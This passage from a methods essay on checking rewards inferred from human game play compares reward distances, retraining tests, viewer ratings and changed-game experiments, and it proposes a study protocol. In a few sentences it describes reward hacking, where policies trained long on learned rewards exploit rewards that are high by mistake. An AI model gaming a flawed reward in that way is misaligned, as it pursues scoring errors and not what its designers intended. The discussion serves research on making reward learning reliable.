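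In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random games, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss from following the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But STARC distances are hard to estimate from samples in larger games. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put five rewards in a sensible order, so they were useful for ranking but not as absolute numbers.

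*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares two rewards more simply, by checking how similarly they rank a set of whole trajectories. This needs no training, but the result depends on having a large and varied enough set.

These measures have two limitations for studies of people. First, they ignore the scale of the reward, which affects how a noisy player behaves. When the designer closes the counter in the two-step kitchen, the original and shaped rewards both rank cooking above walking, so the STARC distance between them is still 0. But the original reward predicts that 8% of players will walk, and the shaped one predicts 20%. A distance of 0 therefore means that a program could safely pursue either reward, but the two can still differ in how often they predict people will do something.

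Second, there is no true reward to compare with, so an observer can measure the distance between rewards inferred from two halves of the data, from two days or by two methods. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards by this distance, reasoning that a reward several methods agree on is more likely to be correct. This holds only if the methods make different assumptions, because two methods that both assume players see every request for help can agree closely and be wrong in the same way.

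### Training a new program on the reward

An inferred reward should be enough to train a new program without data from the original player. To test this, researchers discard the policy they trained along with the reward and use the reward to train another from scratch, preferably in a changed game. Fu and colleagues ran this kind of test with the altered maze described in the first section, and their state-only reward passed.

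Gleave and colleagues got a much worse result with the same method in the same maze. The table gives scores under the true reward, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward used for training | Policy trained along with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Inferred, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

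The policies trained alongside the inferred rewards played nearly as well as one trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the inferred rewards failed even in the original maze. Gleave and colleagues suggest that each inferred reward was accurate only along the paths its own policy took. A new policy starts by exploring other paths, where an inaccurate reward can train it to act wrongly. The two studies' results probably differ because of details of the training. In any case, good play by a policy trained alongside a reward is little evidence that the reward is correct.

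More recent work has found similar failures with rewards learned from people's feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2023 study by McKinney and colleagues in which such rewards could fail to train a new policy that started from a different random seed. The 2025 paper instead uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training continued for much longer than it had during the correction.

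Longer training can do harm because it pushes a program toward the highest rewards, including any that are high by mistake. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which studies rewards for language models, notes that comparing average rewards on held-out examples misses errors in the highest rewards, where they affect training most. An observer should therefore check the states with the highest inferred rewards, even if players rarely reached them.

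Retraining can also mislead in either direction. The program may fail because the training algorithm is poor, even though the reward is right, or succeed because the test never reaches the part of the reward that is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks C above B. A program trained on it correctly goes to A, and the error appears only when A becomes unavailable and the program goes to C instead of B. With human players, nobody can score the new policy, so researchers have to compare its behaviour with what people do or say.

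### Asking players and onlookers

The simplest way to bring people back into the check is to ask them whether the play looks human. Zambetta and colleagues showed 70 people clips of their Mario controller and of the human expert. Only 26% agreed that the controller's play was human-like, compared with 66% for the expert. The best entry in a 2012 competition for human-like Mario programs scored almost the same as the controller, which suggests that the task was hard.

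The viewers did not judge skill reliably. In one group of 17, seven thought the controller played like an expert, and only one thought the real expert did. More importantly, viewers see only a policy, not the reward. They can spot behaviour that no person would produce, but a program that copied the expert's moves without inferring any reward might impress them more.

Players know more than onlookers about what they were trying to do, and an open question can reveal a goal the researchers never thought of, such as the chef's goal of laying a row of onions along the counter. But people's accounts of themselves are often inaccurate, so when a self-report disagrees with an inference, either may be wrong. Lu and colleagues add that checking inferences against self-reports is circular when researchers turned to behaviour because they didn't trust self-reports.

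Their own study with people shows how difficult it is to find an independent standard. Twelve participants played a level and answered a questionnaire about their style. Each then played two new levels, one generated from the language model's assessment of their play and the other from their answers. The language model assessed their play again on both. Its average score for the four traits rose for every participant on the level based on behaviour, but rose for some and fell for others on the level based on the questionnaire.

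The same language model produced the profiles for one set of levels and scored the results for both sets. A higher score also doesn't mean that a level suits the player better, because the score is an average that includes aggression and eagerness to collect. Lu and colleagues present the pilot as exploratory and did not test its results for statistical significance. The pilot would have been more convincing if participants had rated how well each level suited them without knowing which set it came from.

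Players may find it easier to compare rounds than to explain what they want. Researchers could show them pairs of recorded rounds, ask which they would rather have played, and check whether the inferred reward ranks each pair the same way.

### Changing the game and seeing what people do

The strongest check is to change the game, predict how people will respond, and watch them play the new version. The donation task in the cooking-game study has not yet been checked this way, because only programs played it.

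*Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2020), tested inferred rewards by using them to set the scoring in a game for new players. In each 15-second game, players scored points by touching targets that appeared at random and vanished after a second. The researchers inferred rewards from two players, one who touched about 60 targets per game and one who touched about 20. They then used these rewards to set the value of each target for new players, and showed that value by how filled in the target was. The new players knew only that they should score as many points as possible, while the researchers counted how many targets they touched. If the better player's reward captured something about playing well, it should have helped the new players touch more targets.

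In the first experiment, playing with a reward function inferred from the better player seemed to help. People who played with one of these touched 35.1 targets on average, compared with 31.9 for a control group whose targets were all worth one point. But Rucker and colleagues had recruited the groups on different days. When they repeated the experiment with random assignment and 2,021 people, the averages were 33.4 and 33.1, a difference that could easily be chance. This time, one of the weaker player's reward functions appeared to help, with an average of 35.1 (p = 0.034), but that result wouldn't be significant after the correction for multiple tests they had used in the first experiment.

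The weaker player's reward had also failed the simplest check. A program trained on it touched more targets than the person it came from, and its overall touch rate was closer to the better player's. The researchers had also removed negative and extreme values from all the rewards to make them easier for people to follow. They acknowledge that even a perfect player following the altered rewards would no longer behave like the original player. We therefore learn little from the experiment about whether the inferred rewards were right, and more about how hard it is to teach people with a reward in 15 seconds.

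Rucker and colleagues doubt that rewards inferred from people are rewards "in a semantic sense". They cite the Bobo doll experiment, in which children copied an adult's aggression and, in the view of many, were not seeking a reward. They prefer to treat an inferred reward as information about behaviour. That is a sensible default when the reward has only reproduced or predicted play. It is less adequate when the reward correctly predicts how the same people will respond to several different changes, because a mere description of their old behaviour couldn't do that.

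To be useful, a change has to be one for which the rival explanations make different predictions. The player who passes 38% of their onions might want the partner to have one, enjoy putting onions on the counter, expect a favour in return, or pass out of habit at a fixed rate. With β = 1, and assuming that points are the only reason to cook, these explanations predict the following rates of passing:

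| Why the player passes | Partner has left | Last round, just announced | Cooked onion worth half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the partner to have an onion | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Enjoys putting onions on the counter | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Expects a favour in return | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| Habit | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The first two changes together separate the three explanations that involve a reward. All three predict 50% after the last change, so it can't separate them, but it does test an assumption they share. If the player keeps passing 38% of the time, all three predictions are wrong, and the observer should reconsider the noisy-rationality formula, the value of β, or whether the player noticed the change. A good study needs both tests that separate the explanations and tests of the assumptions they share.

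### A protocol for a study of human players

A study of the cooking game could combine these checks. It should begin by running simulated players through the whole planned session. Some should follow the assumed formula and others break it, for example by missing requests or returning favours. If the analysis can't tell the main explanations apart even for these players, the researchers need different levels or more rounds. They should then decide on the features, exclusions and thresholds for success before recording any human players.

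The human participants need to practice until each has passed an onion and seen the partner use it. The record should include every option the player had at each moment, what was visible on the screen, and what the partner had done earlier.

Each person should then play under several conditions, in random order. The researchers can vary the rules by moving the counter or changing how much soup is worth. The partner can be a person or a program, and helpful or unhelpful. The researchers can vary the stakes by paying participants per soup in some rounds and a flat rate in others. They should tell participants the truth about who the partner is, because the comparison between people and programs depends on what participants believe.

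This takes time because telling a 27% rate of passing from a 38% rate in a single player requires about 150 choices per condition, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Players in the cooking-game study carried about ten onions a minute, so each condition would take 15 minutes per person, and four would take an hour. Each would take longer if one choice influences the next. Researchers without that much time can pool data across players, as long as they draw conclusions only about the group.

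The researchers should infer rewards from play in some of the conditions, then publish their predictions for the other conditions before anyone plays them. They should make the same predictions using a model that imitates players without inferring a reward, and again using each player's reward swapped for another player's. If the swapped rewards predict just as well, the researchers have learned only what people have in common.

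Every player should return on another day and repeat the original condition along with some new ones. The repeat shows how consistent each player is when the game stays the same, and no prediction for an individual can be expected to be much more accurate than that consistency allows. Researchers can also compare the rewards inferred from the two days, both by their STARC distance and by the rates of passing they predict.

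Finally, the results should include a range of rewards for each player, not just the best estimate. If a player passes 38% of their onions over 150 choices, the 95% range for that rate is about 30% to 46%. With β = 1, this means passing is worth between 0.15 and 0.82 of a cooked onion. The choice of β adds uncertainty, since the same 38% implies a value of 0 if β is 0.5 and 0.75 if β is 2. The researchers should include both sources of uncertainty in their predictions for each changed game.
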